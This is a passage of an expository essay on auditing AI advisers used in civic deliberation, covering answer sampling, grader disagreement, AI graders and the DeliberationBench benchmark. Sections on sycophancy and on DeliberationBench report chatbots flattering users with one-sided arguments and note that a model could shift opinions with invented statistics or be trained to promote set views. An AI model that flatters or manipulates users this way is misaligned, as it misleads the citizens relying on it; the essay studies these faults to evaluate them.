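People who get the same information don't all understand it equally well. An advisory committee vetted the materials for Meta's 2023 forum, and every participant could read the same explanation of how chatbots work. According to Chang and colleagues, most participants in all four countries still got a basic question wrong after a weekend on the subject. Only 37 percent of the Americans and 49 percent of the Germans picked the accurate definition. In Brazil the share was 36.5 percent, slightly lower than before the event.

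Some of them might have understood it with an example from their own work, or with three plain sentences in place of a page. A participant who already knows the subject would find the same help tedious. This is a good argument for letting an adviser adjust to each person, which would most help those who struggle most with a standard booklet.

That argument supports varying the explanation, but it doesn't require varying the facts. An organizer could let the vocabulary, length and examples differ while requiring every answer about a proposal to include the same figures and the same main arguments on each side. Explanation and facts can't be separated perfectly. If the adviser explains a carbon tax to a truck driver through the price of diesel, that example makes the tax look expensive. But reviewers can compare the simple and detailed versions of an answer and object when one of them omits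 a drawback.

### What the Meta forum's participants wanted

The forum's majorities for standardized responses and for personalization with the user's permission overlapped. In Brazil, 61 percent supported standardized responses and 83 percent supported personalization, so at least 44 percent supported both. The overlap was at least 35 percent in the United States and 15 percent in Germany.

Chang and colleagues interpret this as a wish for consent, with participants willing to let chatbots use personal data, but not by default. The answers about past conversations fit that reading. After deliberating, 25 to 38 percent of participants, depending on the country, favored using a person's earlier chats without telling them. Support was 74 to 84 percent if the user knew, and 78 to 88 percent if the user could also see and delete the history.

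Deliberation somewhat increased support for standardized responses, from 51 to 61 percent in Brazil and from 49 to 57 percent in Germany. Support also rose in Spain and the United States, but the change in average ratings there was small enough to be chance. In Germany, support for consistent answers from chatbots meant for information also rose, from 63 to 75 percent, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 11 points. Much of that increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

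The forum's participants were thinking about chatbots in general, not about an adviser that people consult before a joint decision. Consent justifies less in that situation, because the other members of a participant's small group also have to argue with whatever that person's adviser said, and they never agreed to this. A participant can reasonably choose simpler language, but choosing to hear fewer of the arguments affects the whole group.

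## Checking a sample of answers: what it can and cannot show

An organizer who has fixed the adviser's model, memory and sources still doesn't know whether its answers are good, and there are usually too many to read. The obvious compromise is to review a sample. This is good at finding common factual errors but much worse at finding slant, the fault that review by rivals catches best in a printed text.

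### Invented questions and real transcripts

Organizers can write test questions and grade the replies before launch, or they can grade real transcripts afterwards. Only testing before launch can stop a bad answer from reaching anyone. It also lets testers repeat a question, or change one detail and see whether the answer changes.

Testers have to guess what people will ask. A Los Angeles voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, and she then asked for strategic advice. A tester who sent only her first question would have recorded a refusal and missed the second request.

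Transcripts contain the questions people asked, including their follow-ups and false premises. But reviewers can't tell from a transcript how the adviser would have answered someone else, or how it would answer questions nobody has asked yet.

### An error rate of zero

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), an audit by a nonpartisan American group, shows how much a sample's error rate depends on the choice of test questions. In September and October 2025, the researchers collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries about how to register and when the elections were. They found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 answers, to a longer list of questions about fewer states, and found no errors.

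The improvement is probably real, but the zero is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Around February 2, Google began replacing its written summaries, which had averaged about 225 words, with a bare list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no claims that could be false.

The accurate answers also left things out. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9 percent of the time. States United coded these lists as accurate but incomplete because everyone on them was running.

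*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a June study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six newer models and got a much worse result. Of the English answers to ordinary voting questions, 6 percent were inaccurate, another 6 percent outdated and 16 percent incomplete. The researchers chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed, and they asked about awkward details, so the result doesn't show that chatbots had deteriorated since February. For example, when asked whether Pennsylvania tells voters about mistakes on their mail ballots, every model gave an outdated answer in English or Spanish, missing a 2025 court ruling that a wrong date alone cannot disqualify a ballot.

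An error rate depends on the questions as much as on the adviser, so an organizer who writes easy questions can honestly report a very low rate. The simplest protection is to let both sides of the dispute write some of the questions, since opponents of a proposal will know where an answer is likely to give their case too little weight.

De la Fuente and colleagues also wrote a complete answer to each question before they graded anything, which made omissions easier to spot. Organizers could do this too. A list of the points that any answer about a proposal's cost must include is a fixed text, so rivals can vet it as they would a briefing document.

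### Collecting answers is cheap

MJRC's *AI Information Map*, a media research project, put 20 questions about Hungary to ten AI assistants in English and Hungarian, using thousands of phrasings, and archived about 320,000 answers. The published findings rest on 400 coded runs, or one answer in 800. In those runs, the coders recorded 5,621 instances of an assistant using, recommending or warning against a source, but they did not assess whether any answer was accurate, balanced or complete. One person spending two minutes on each answer would need about five working years to read the whole archive, and judging each answer's balance would take longer.

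Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) describe an even larger American study in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They asked 12 models 573 questions about the presidential race, each in 22 ways, almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. They spent about $33,500, or a fifth of a cent per answer, not counting free credits from two of the companies. At two minutes an answer, human graders would have needed more than 250 working years to grade them all.

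The researchers used software to track changes instead. It turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and then compared embeddings from different days. For two lists **u** and **v**, the distance is

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Cen and colleagues found slow drifts and sudden jumps. Some jumps matched announced model updates, and others had no known explanation.

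This would make a good alarm for an adviser that runs for months. The organizer could ask it the same fifty questions every morning and have people read the answers whenever the distances jump. The alarm can't replace grading, because an adviser that gives the same wrong answer every day has a distance of zero. It may also miss an answer that reverses its meaning, since adding "not" to a sentence can change its embedding very little.

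### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose reviewers had picked 300 at random from the roughly 6,600 answers that BallotBot gave its 732 users, and had found no faults. If a share *p* of all the answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the reviewers could say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate was below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives nearly the same result. About 66 of the 6,600 answers might still be bad.

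That is a lot of assurance for about ten hours' reading, but whether it is enough depends on how serious the faults are. An organizer could accept 66 clumsy summaries, but not 66 people with the wrong deadline. The figure of 66 also holds only if reviewers notice every fault they read. If they catch only seven in ten, a clean sample is compatible with about 94 bad answers.

Slant needs far larger samples. Suppose reviewers mark which side each answer favors, and the adviser favors supporters in 52 percent of answers and opponents in 48 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this lean, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the reviewers need

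*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

independent graded answers, about three quarters of everything BallotBot wrote. Balanced answers don't count towards the total. If reviewers judged half the answers to be balanced, they would have to read about 9,800, which is more than exist.

| Answers graded | Fault rate still possible if reviewers find none | Smallest lean they would detect four times in five |
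|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 64 to 36 |
| 300 | 1% | 58 to 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 54 to 46 |
| 4,900 | 0.06% | 52 to 48 |

Checking 300 answers can nearly rule out frequent errors, but it would reliably reveal only a fairly blatant slant. No amount of grading can show whether a lean of 52 to 48 would change anyone's vote.

### Nine answers to one person

These calculations assume that the graded answers are independent, but the nine or so answers each BallotBot user received are not. A mistake in the second answer can carry through to the ninth, and someone worried about taxes tends to keep asking about taxes.

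Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which a sample has to grow:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers graded per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With nine answers per person and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 2.6, which raises the required sample from 4,900 answers to about 12,700. The 0.2 is illustrative, because Ash and colleagues did not report *ρ* for BallotBot. Even a *ρ* of 0.05 would require about 6,900 answers, slightly more than BallotBot produced in total.

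Reviewers can avoid the problem by grading only one answer per person. That works for a sample of 300 answers. When reviewers are checking for slant, it limits them to 732 answers, which is enough to detect a lean of about 55 to 45.

Faults also cluster by question. If twenty people ask about the same obscure clause and the software fails to find the passage each time, all twenty get a bad answer. A random sample of 300 answers would miss all twenty about 39 percent of the time.

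### Choosing which answers to read

A purely random sample consists mostly of answers to common questions. Reviewers can do better with stratified sampling, dividing the answers into groups and sampling each group separately.

Answers are easiest to divide by topic. Reviewers might check 100 answers on each of BallotBot's three ballot measures. If they found no faults in all 300, the overall fault rate would be below about 1 percent, but the rate for any one measure could still be 3 percent. To show that the rate is below about 1 percent for each measure, they would need 900 faultless answers, 300 on each.

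Language is an obvious way to divide the users. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71 percent of English answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. If 5 percent of an adviser's users wrote in Spanish, a random sample of 300 answers would include about 15 of theirs, too few to show such a gap clearly.

Reviewers can also choose answers by risk. Suppose 130 of the 6,600 answers told people how or when to vote. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. Reviewers could instead read all 130 and draw the other 170 at random from the remaining answers. If they found no faults, up to 1.7 percent of the remaining answers could still be faulty. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept in return for reading every answer that could lead someone to lose their vote.

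When reviewers combine the groups, they must weight each by its real size, or the risky answers will distort the overall rate. They also need to calculate the adviser's rate among answers about the decision, rather than among all its answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and attributes this partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, the same figure would allow up to a tenth of those to be biased.

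Software can help pick out difficult cases. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, had three language models code each post. A human then checked a sample that included extra posts the models had coded differently. The sample also included some posts they had coded the same way, which matters because models can make the same mistake.

Checking only the answers that software flags is a common mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains, in describing its own human check, that reading the messages a classifier has flagged shows how often the flags are right, but not how much the classifier missed. If an AI flags 200 of BallotBot's 6,600 answers, people still need to sample the other 6,400.

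### Faults that no single answer shows

Reviewers can easily miss an omission because nothing in the answer points to it. What an answer omits also depends on how people ask the question. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials can check the signature if a voter leaves the field blank. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. A tester who asked only the direct question would have correctly concluded that the models could state the rule, but would have missed how often they left it out when asked the kind of broader question most voters would ask.

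Slant can also build up over a conversation. For example, the early answers might each give a benefit and a cost, while the later ones follow the user's interest and give only benefits. To catch this, reviewers have to read whole conversations and list the main arguments each user had seen by the end. Reviewing 300 conversations of nine answers each would take about 90 hours.

Even someone who reads a whole conversation cannot see how the adviser's answers differ between groups of participants. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterms. He kept the search results the same and changed only a short stored memory about the user. When the memory recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media, the models' citations shifted to the right, and citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories rose by 6.3 percentage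 points. Someone grading one of those answers might notice a poor source, but could not know that another user would not have been shown it.

The Hungarian archive contains a similar gap. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3 percent of citations when MJRC asked in Hungarian and 3.7 percent when it asked in English.

To find such differences, reviewers have to compare groups. If an adviser omits the main objection in 10 percent of its answers to tenants and 20 percent of its answers to landlords, reviewers need about 200 independent answers from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Before launch, testers can use matched questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing political sides, and a grader compares the two replies. Real users don't ask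 questions in matched pairs, so this method works much better in a test than on transcripts.

### When the graders disagree

Rival stakeholders should grade the sample for the same reason that they vet a briefing. They will disagree, and their disagreement can affect the result more than the sample size does.

Even colleagues can differ considerably over whether a source supports a claim. In a study of a chatbot about data centers, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, had pairs of researchers check whether the chatbot's sources supported 185 of its claims. The two people in each pair agreed 88.6 percent of the time, but most claims were fine, and those are easy to agree about. The published totals imply that both people flagged only seven claims as unsupported, while only one person in the pair flagged another 21. The fault rate was 4 percent if both people had to object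 for a claim to count, and 15 percent if one objection was enough.

None of these researchers was campaigning for or against a data center, and it is simpler to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether an answer is fair. Two campaigns grading answers for slant would probably disagree much more. An organizer could publish the share of answers that at least one side objected to and the share that both did. Someone neutral should review the objections that came from only one side, since a campaign has an incentive to object to anything that hurts it. But a real slant would also show up in those objections, so the organizer shouldn't hide them by averaging the two sides' grades.

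### AI graders

A language model could grade all 6,600 answers overnight. The organizer would no longer need a sample to judge the answers, but would have to check whether the model graded them correctly.

Pačes-Wiles and colleagues tested two models as graders on the same 185 claims. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 90.0 percent of the time, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other, and the much newer GPT-6 Astra agreed 85.1 percent of the time. GPT-4o's higher figure is weak evidence that it is the better grader, because the humans had approved 90.5 percent of the claims, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them more often than either model.

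The models differed in strictness. GPT-4o flagged 3.8 percent of the claims, the humans 9.5 percent on average and GPT-6 Astra 13.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra may have been too strict, or it may have found faults that people overlooked. Someone would have to recheck the disputed claims to find out. On the full benchmark, the share of supported claims was 98.4 percent with one grader and 90.6 percent with the other, and the researchers sensibly report both.

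AI graders agree with one another about political balance more than people do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of judgments about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The models are consistent, but their shared judgments could still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because people have biases such as deference to authority.

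AI graders sometimes disagree about whether replies are even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, failed to engage with the request. A campaign would not have passed that pair if its own argument had been the one the reply failed to engage with.

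Adding more AI graders helps less than it seems. A majority vote of three graders, each right 90 percent of the time, would be right 97 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but only 90 percent if they all made the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that its AI graders' errors were not independent, so voting did not reliably improve accuracy. One of the stronger models in that study also changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Anyone using AI to compare answers given to different groups should run each comparison in both orders.

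When a language model grades the answers, people need to check enough of its grades to know how often it is wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues had a language model grade 600 answers to leading questions about election controversies. Analysts reviewed 5 percent of them, or 30 answers, and put the grader's accuracy at between 92 and 100 percent. Even if the grader got all 30 right, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

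For ordinary voting questions, the same team had a model compare each answer with the prepared reference and list possible errors and omissions. Seven analysts then decided on the grade. This safer division of labor suits an AI adviser well, though reviewers should also read some answers without seeing the model's list, in case they come to rely on it.

Organizers should also state who graded the answers. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) includes a correction from its authors, who had called a check "human validation" when Claude Opus had done it.

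Current models are stronger than most of the graders in these studies and will probably get better at checking claims against sources. Progress in detecting slant will be harder to show because, as Anthropic acknowledges, there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### Privacy, and corrections before the vote

Transcripts of conversations with an adviser are sensitive. People mention their jobs, their rent and their politics, and European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. In an assembly of forty people, a reviewer might recognize a participant from a single question.

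Review by rivals makes this worse, because a campaign would like to have a list of voters' real doubts. Neutral staff could pick the sample and remove identifying details before the campaigns see it. But if they remove a phrase like "as a landlord", nobody can check whether landlords get different answers. Staff could keep a broad label for the group and delete the other identifying details. Participants should know before their first question that someone may read the conversation.

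Privacy also makes corrections harder. To tell people they got a wrong answer, the organizer has to know who they are. Posting the correction in the chatbot avoids this but reaches few of them. In the week after the first survey, only about 14 percent of BallotBot's users opened it again, although Ash and colleagues had sent everyone a reminder with a link. Voting in California had begun before the experiment did, so some users could have voted the same day they used the chatbot.

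Reviewers should therefore start on the first day and grade a few answers at a time. If one answer in fifty has a fault, there is a 45 percent chance that the first 30 graded answers include a faulty one, and an 87 percent chance that the first 100 do. At a weekend assembly, two people could grade 100 of Saturday's answers in under two hours each, and the organizers could announce any corrections to the whole room on Sunday morning.

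The organizers can correct a wrong figure or date with an announcement. But if the reviewers find that fifty people heard mostly one side of the argument, an announcement won't fix it. The organizers would have to give each of those people the arguments they missed, with enough time left to think about them.

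## Judging an adviser by how it changes opinions: DeliberationBench

Anyone who grades an adviser's answers for slant has to decide what a balanced answer looks like, and graders will often disagree. Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx suggest measuring how the adviser changes people's opinions instead. Their benchmark, *DeliberationBench*, compares those changes with the ones seen in earlier deliberative polls, whose participants had read vetted briefings, argued in small groups and questioned experts. If people who discuss a wealth tax with a chatbot change their minds in roughly the way the polls' participants did, that counts in the chatbot's favor.

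I think judging an adviser by how it changes opinions is more useful for detecting possible problems than for certifying that the adviser is sound. An organizer can learn more by comparing the adviser with the vetted document in a randomized pilot than by using the old polls.

### Why use past polls as the standard?

People who learn something relevant ought to be able to change their minds, so a change of opinion isn't a fault in itself. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that rewarding chatbots for leaving views unchanged could lead the chatbots to stop people from changing their minds even when those people want to. But a developer who listed which changes are good and which are bad would have to take a side on the wealth tax.

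A procedural standard is meant to avoid this. Republicans and Democrats can disagree about what voters should conclude, as long as they agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way for voters to form opinions. The researchers also argue that participants in these polls gain knowledge, meet people who disagree with them, and change their views mainly for reasons they recognize and accept. They openly ask readers to assume that these good influences cause most of the opinion change.

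The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation involving 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. When the statements in a room were more favorable to a proposal, the room's average opinion moved further towards it. A one-step increase in favorability, on a scale from opposition to neutrality to support, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points out of 10. The link was stronger where speakers gave examples or anecdotes, which suggests that people were responding to reasons. But new ideas made no measurable difference, and people who had said nothing on the proposal moved too. Some participants may have drifted towards the opinion they heard most often, which the study can't rule out because it observed the discussions without varying them.

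### Sixty-five proposals and six chatbots

The benchmark uses the American results of four polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three were America in One Room events, which supply 29 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The fourth was Meta's 2023 forum, which supplies 36 questions about how chatbots should behave.

The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, had a conversation, and rated them again.

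Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic. The chat window offered an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The researchers instructed the model only to keep its name and maker secret. They did not restrict it to approved documents, so the results describe ordinary chatbots better than they describe an adviser like BallotBot.

The remaining quarter, the control group, talked to the chatbot about travel. The researchers needed this group because more than half of the questions were about chatbots, and ten minutes with any chatbot might change someone's opinion of them.

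On average, the people who discussed policy sent 6.6 messages in ten minutes. About 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions, counting movement in either direction.

### How closely did the changes match?

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the poll's change on proposal *i*, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the chatbots' change, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all the proposals, the usual measure of correlation is

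*r* = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*)²)

The correlation is 1 when the two sets of changes rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

The changes were positively correlated for both the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no evidence of a correlation in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

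*DeliberationBench* shows the strength of the correlations and their uncertainty in charts but doesn't state the figures in the text. The p-values don't measure strength directly, but they allow a rough estimate. In an ordinary test on 29 independent questions, p = 0.02 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.69. For 36 questions and p = 0.01, the correlation is about 0.42, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.66.

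These are my estimates, and the questions aren't fully independent, since three of them ask about ranked-choice voting (in local, state and congressional elections). Still, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that the polls' results accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' effects. The underlying relationship may well be stronger, because random error in both sets of averages tends to weaken a correlation.

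The travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic itself, so its averages were noisier and a real correlation would have been harder to detect. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, though it makes it less likely that the match came just from answering the questions twice.

The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on one topic, emissions targets, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, which seems plausible, a comparison of two models on one question would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. That is roughly as much as the average person's opinion changed, so smaller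 differences between models could easily have gone unnoticed.

Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. But DeliberationBench detected no matching difference in how the two models changed opinions, which is another reason not to use participants' ratings to check a model's influence.

### A good correlation can hide a wrong direction

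Two sets of opinion changes can be perfectly correlated and still differ in ways an organizer would care about. Suppose a poll changed average support for three proposals by +0.2, +0.6 and −0.4 points, and a chatbot changed it by +1.4, +2.2 and +0.2. The correlation is exactly 1, because each of the chatbot's figures is one more than twice the poll's. But the chatbot moved people much further on the first two proposals and in the opposite direction on the third.

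This also weakens the study's reassuring finding that the correlation held within groups of people who began with similar attitudes. That finding seems to count against the worry that chatbots just push everyone further the way they already lean. But if a chatbot pushed initial supporters up by the same half point on every proposal, the correlation among those supporters wouldn't change, so the size of the gap on each proposal is more informative.

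The average may also not move if a chatbot misleads half of its users into supporting a proposal and the other half into opposing it. Some of this should show up as a wider spread of opinions. Among chatbot users, the standard deviation of ratings rose by 0.11 points on the American policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls.

A rise of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it can come from substantial movement. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a chatbot pushes a random half of its users up by 0.8 points and the rest down by 0.8. The average stays where it was, and the new standard deviation is

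√(3² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.10

So everyone's opinion has moved by nearly a point, but the spread has risen by only 0.1. The experiment's results are consistent with this, but they don't show that it happened.

The evidence that talking about policy caused the rise is weak. The increase from before to after was significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it grew by 0.03, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The researchers hadn't planned this partisan analysis in advance.

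Much of the fall in the spread of opinions in the polls might have happened without deliberation. Goyal and colleagues found that in the 2023 forum, across all four countries, the variance of opinions (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 9.3 percent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 percent among people who only answered the survey twice. In Meta's 2022 forum, on the metaverse, variance rose on 28 of 71 questions after deliberation. So if a chatbot leaves people further apart on some question, a good discussion might have done the same.

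Goyal and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the ranking of participants from least to most favorable changes. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of participants in which the person who was more favorable before is still more favorable afterwards, minus the share in which the order reverses. In the 2023 forum, τ was typically 0.327 after deliberation and 0.385 without it, so about 34 percent of pairs reversed with deliberation and 31 percent without. An organizer could use τ to detect changes in opinion that don't show up in the average. It wouldn't show whether those changes were good, because false information handed out at random would also change the ranking.

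### Was flattery to blame?

The benchmark's creators suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why opinions didn't converge, though they didn't test this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the effect of sycophancy on 1,500 people making choices such as how to invest money, how much to give to someone else and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

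The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, this effect weakened, and they could no longer distinguish the result from having no chat. Sycophancy seems to push people apart, but the information in the ordinary chatbot's answers outweighed that effect.

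Most of these tasks were less partisan than a wealth tax, so the experiment doesn't settle what happened in DeliberationBench. It does show that reading a chatbot's answers and measuring their effects can lead to opposite conclusions. On 23 of the 30 tasks, the chatbot gave significantly more arguments for the user's side. Two campaigns reading the transcripts would have found plenty to object to, but someone who looked only at the final choices would have found nothing wrong.

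### The right direction for the wrong reasons

The harder problem is that *DeliberationBench* doesn't examine the reasons a chatbot gives. Suppose deliberation increased support for nuclear power because participants learned about newer reactor designs. A chatbot could produce the same increase by inventing a statistic about coal, and it would get the same score. *DeliberationBench* calls its benchmark procedural because the standard comes from a fair procedure, but it still judges the chatbot by an outcome, namely how people's opinions change.

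Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of how fairly a model represents different viewpoints. They consider a correlation near zero or below it a cause for concern, but they do not aim for a correlation of 1.

For the same reason, DeliberationBench warns developers against optimizing for the benchmark. I think the warning is essential. A company that trained a model to reproduce the polls' results would in effect be rewarding it for promoting 65 political opinions by whatever means worked. The procedural standard was supposed to make it unnecessary to agree on such a list of opinions.

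A chatbot may also do better than the poll by telling someone an important fact that the briefing left out, which might move that person's opinion the other way. The researchers say it would be wrong to penalize this, and recommend investigating large differences from the poll one by one. They would be especially suspicious of a difference that benefits the company that made the model.

The standard has its own limits. Experts chose what went into the polls' briefings, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can make that choice neutrally. All the data are American, and the idea of desirable influence comes from Western liberal democracy. Users of the benchmark must also assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way.

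Polls also go out of date. DeliberationBench left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Even an unchanged question can come to mean something different. One of the 2021 proposals was to eliminate greenhouse gas emissions from coal, ideally by 2035, which was 14 years away then and is nine years away in 2026. Someone who supported it in 2021 could reasonably oppose it now, and a chatbot that explained why would score worse for doing so.

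No deliberative poll exists for most local decisions, such as the redesign of a particular street. A city that could afford to hold one would hardly need the chatbot's effect as a substitute.

Experiments with thousands of people are also expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate the users for each new model in software and recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation against human data first, which will be important. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that groups of language models showed much less diversity of perspective than human groups, and that the models' views spread out during deliberation while human views converged. Simulating one person's chat is a different task, but simulated users with too narrow a range of views could miss the kind of divergence that the human experiment found.

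### A pilot that compares the adviser with the document

An organizer who has a vetted document on the question can avoid several of these problems by using it as the standard instead of the old poll. The document covers the right question and uses current facts, and people on both sides have already reviewed it. The organizer randomly assigns people to read the document or use the adviser, asks for their opinions before and after, and compares the changes. If the adviser is meant to supplement the document, one group should get the document alone and the other should get both.

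Researchers have run experiments like this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes randomly assigning people to a conversation with an AI or a fixed message written by one, and asking them the same attitude questions before and after. Ash and colleagues' experiment with BallotBot and California's guide was closer still, but its estimates of the effect on votes were imprecise. An organizer deciding whether to launch an adviser needs a more precise estimate and a rule for acting on it.

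The organizer should set the largest acceptable difference between the two groups in advance, preferably with the agreement of both sides. The adviser passes only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. If the interval extends beyond it, the launch doesn't go ahead, even if the only reason is that too few people took part. Requiring just "no significant difference" would be a bad rule, because the smaller the pilot, the easier it is to pass.

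Suppose the limit is *δ* points on a 0–10 scale and individual changes have a standard deviation of *σ*. If the adviser and the document really have the same average effect, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing is about

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.645 + 1.282)² / *δ*²

This uses a 90 percent confidence interval, the usual choice for showing that two effects are close enough. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the numbers are:

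| Largest acceptable gap, in points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 275 |
| 0.3 | 760 |
| 0.2 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 6,900 |

Testing against a limit of 0.3 therefore takes about 1,500 people, roughly as many as Ash and colleagues recruited. To show that the adviser changes the share of yes votes by less than three percentage points either way, the organizer would need more, about 4,800 people in each group if opinion is evenly divided. A citizens' assembly of forty people would have to recruit outsiders for such a test.

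Some participants will also drop out. Ash and colleagues lost 20.1 percent of theirs before the second survey a week later, and 37.6 percent before the post-election survey. An organizer with similar losses would have to start with about 950 people in each group to have 760 left after a week.

Testing several proposals makes the pilot harder to pass. If a harmless adviser has an 80 percent chance of passing on each of ten proposals, and the results are independent, it has only about an 11 percent chance of passing on all ten. The organizer can recruit more people or name the few proposals that matter most, but must do so before seeing any results.

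The organizer should also set separate limits for initial supporters and initial opponents, so that opposite effects can't cancel out. This requires enough people in each group. The organizer could also ask what people understood. *CivicChats* describes a study in progress that compares three versions of a voting chatbot with non-chatbot sources. The study measures how well voters understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, how well they justify their position, and how stable these outcomes are. Even if the adviser's users changed their opinions by the same amount as the document's readers, questions about the main arguments on each side could show that the users had heard only one side.

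Even a large pilot will miss rare faults. If the adviser badly misleads one person in a hundred and moves that person by five points, the average changes by 0.05 points, well within every limit in the table. Organizers therefore need to check answers for serious errors as well. They also need to repeat the pilot when they change the model or its instructions, because the result applies only to the version they tested.

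When an adviser fails, the organizer should read the conversations of the people whose opinions changed most, and show those conversations to both sides with identifying details removed. The fault may be in the document. The Lausanne briefing, for example, left out the plan's price. If the plan had been more divisive, some of the people who asked Flo for the price might have turned against the plan, and the adviser would have failed for giving them a relevant fact. If the document is at fault, the organizer should correct it and run the pilot again.

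## Approving each answer before it is given: jury questions and prepared replies

A pilot can test an adviser as a whole, and a sample can catch its common mistakes, but neither lets opponents read a particular answer before a participant does. American courts have allowed this for decades when juries ask questions. Their procedure is too slow for a chatbot to copy outright, but it can be adapted if the adviser gives the same prepared reply to everyone who asks the same question.

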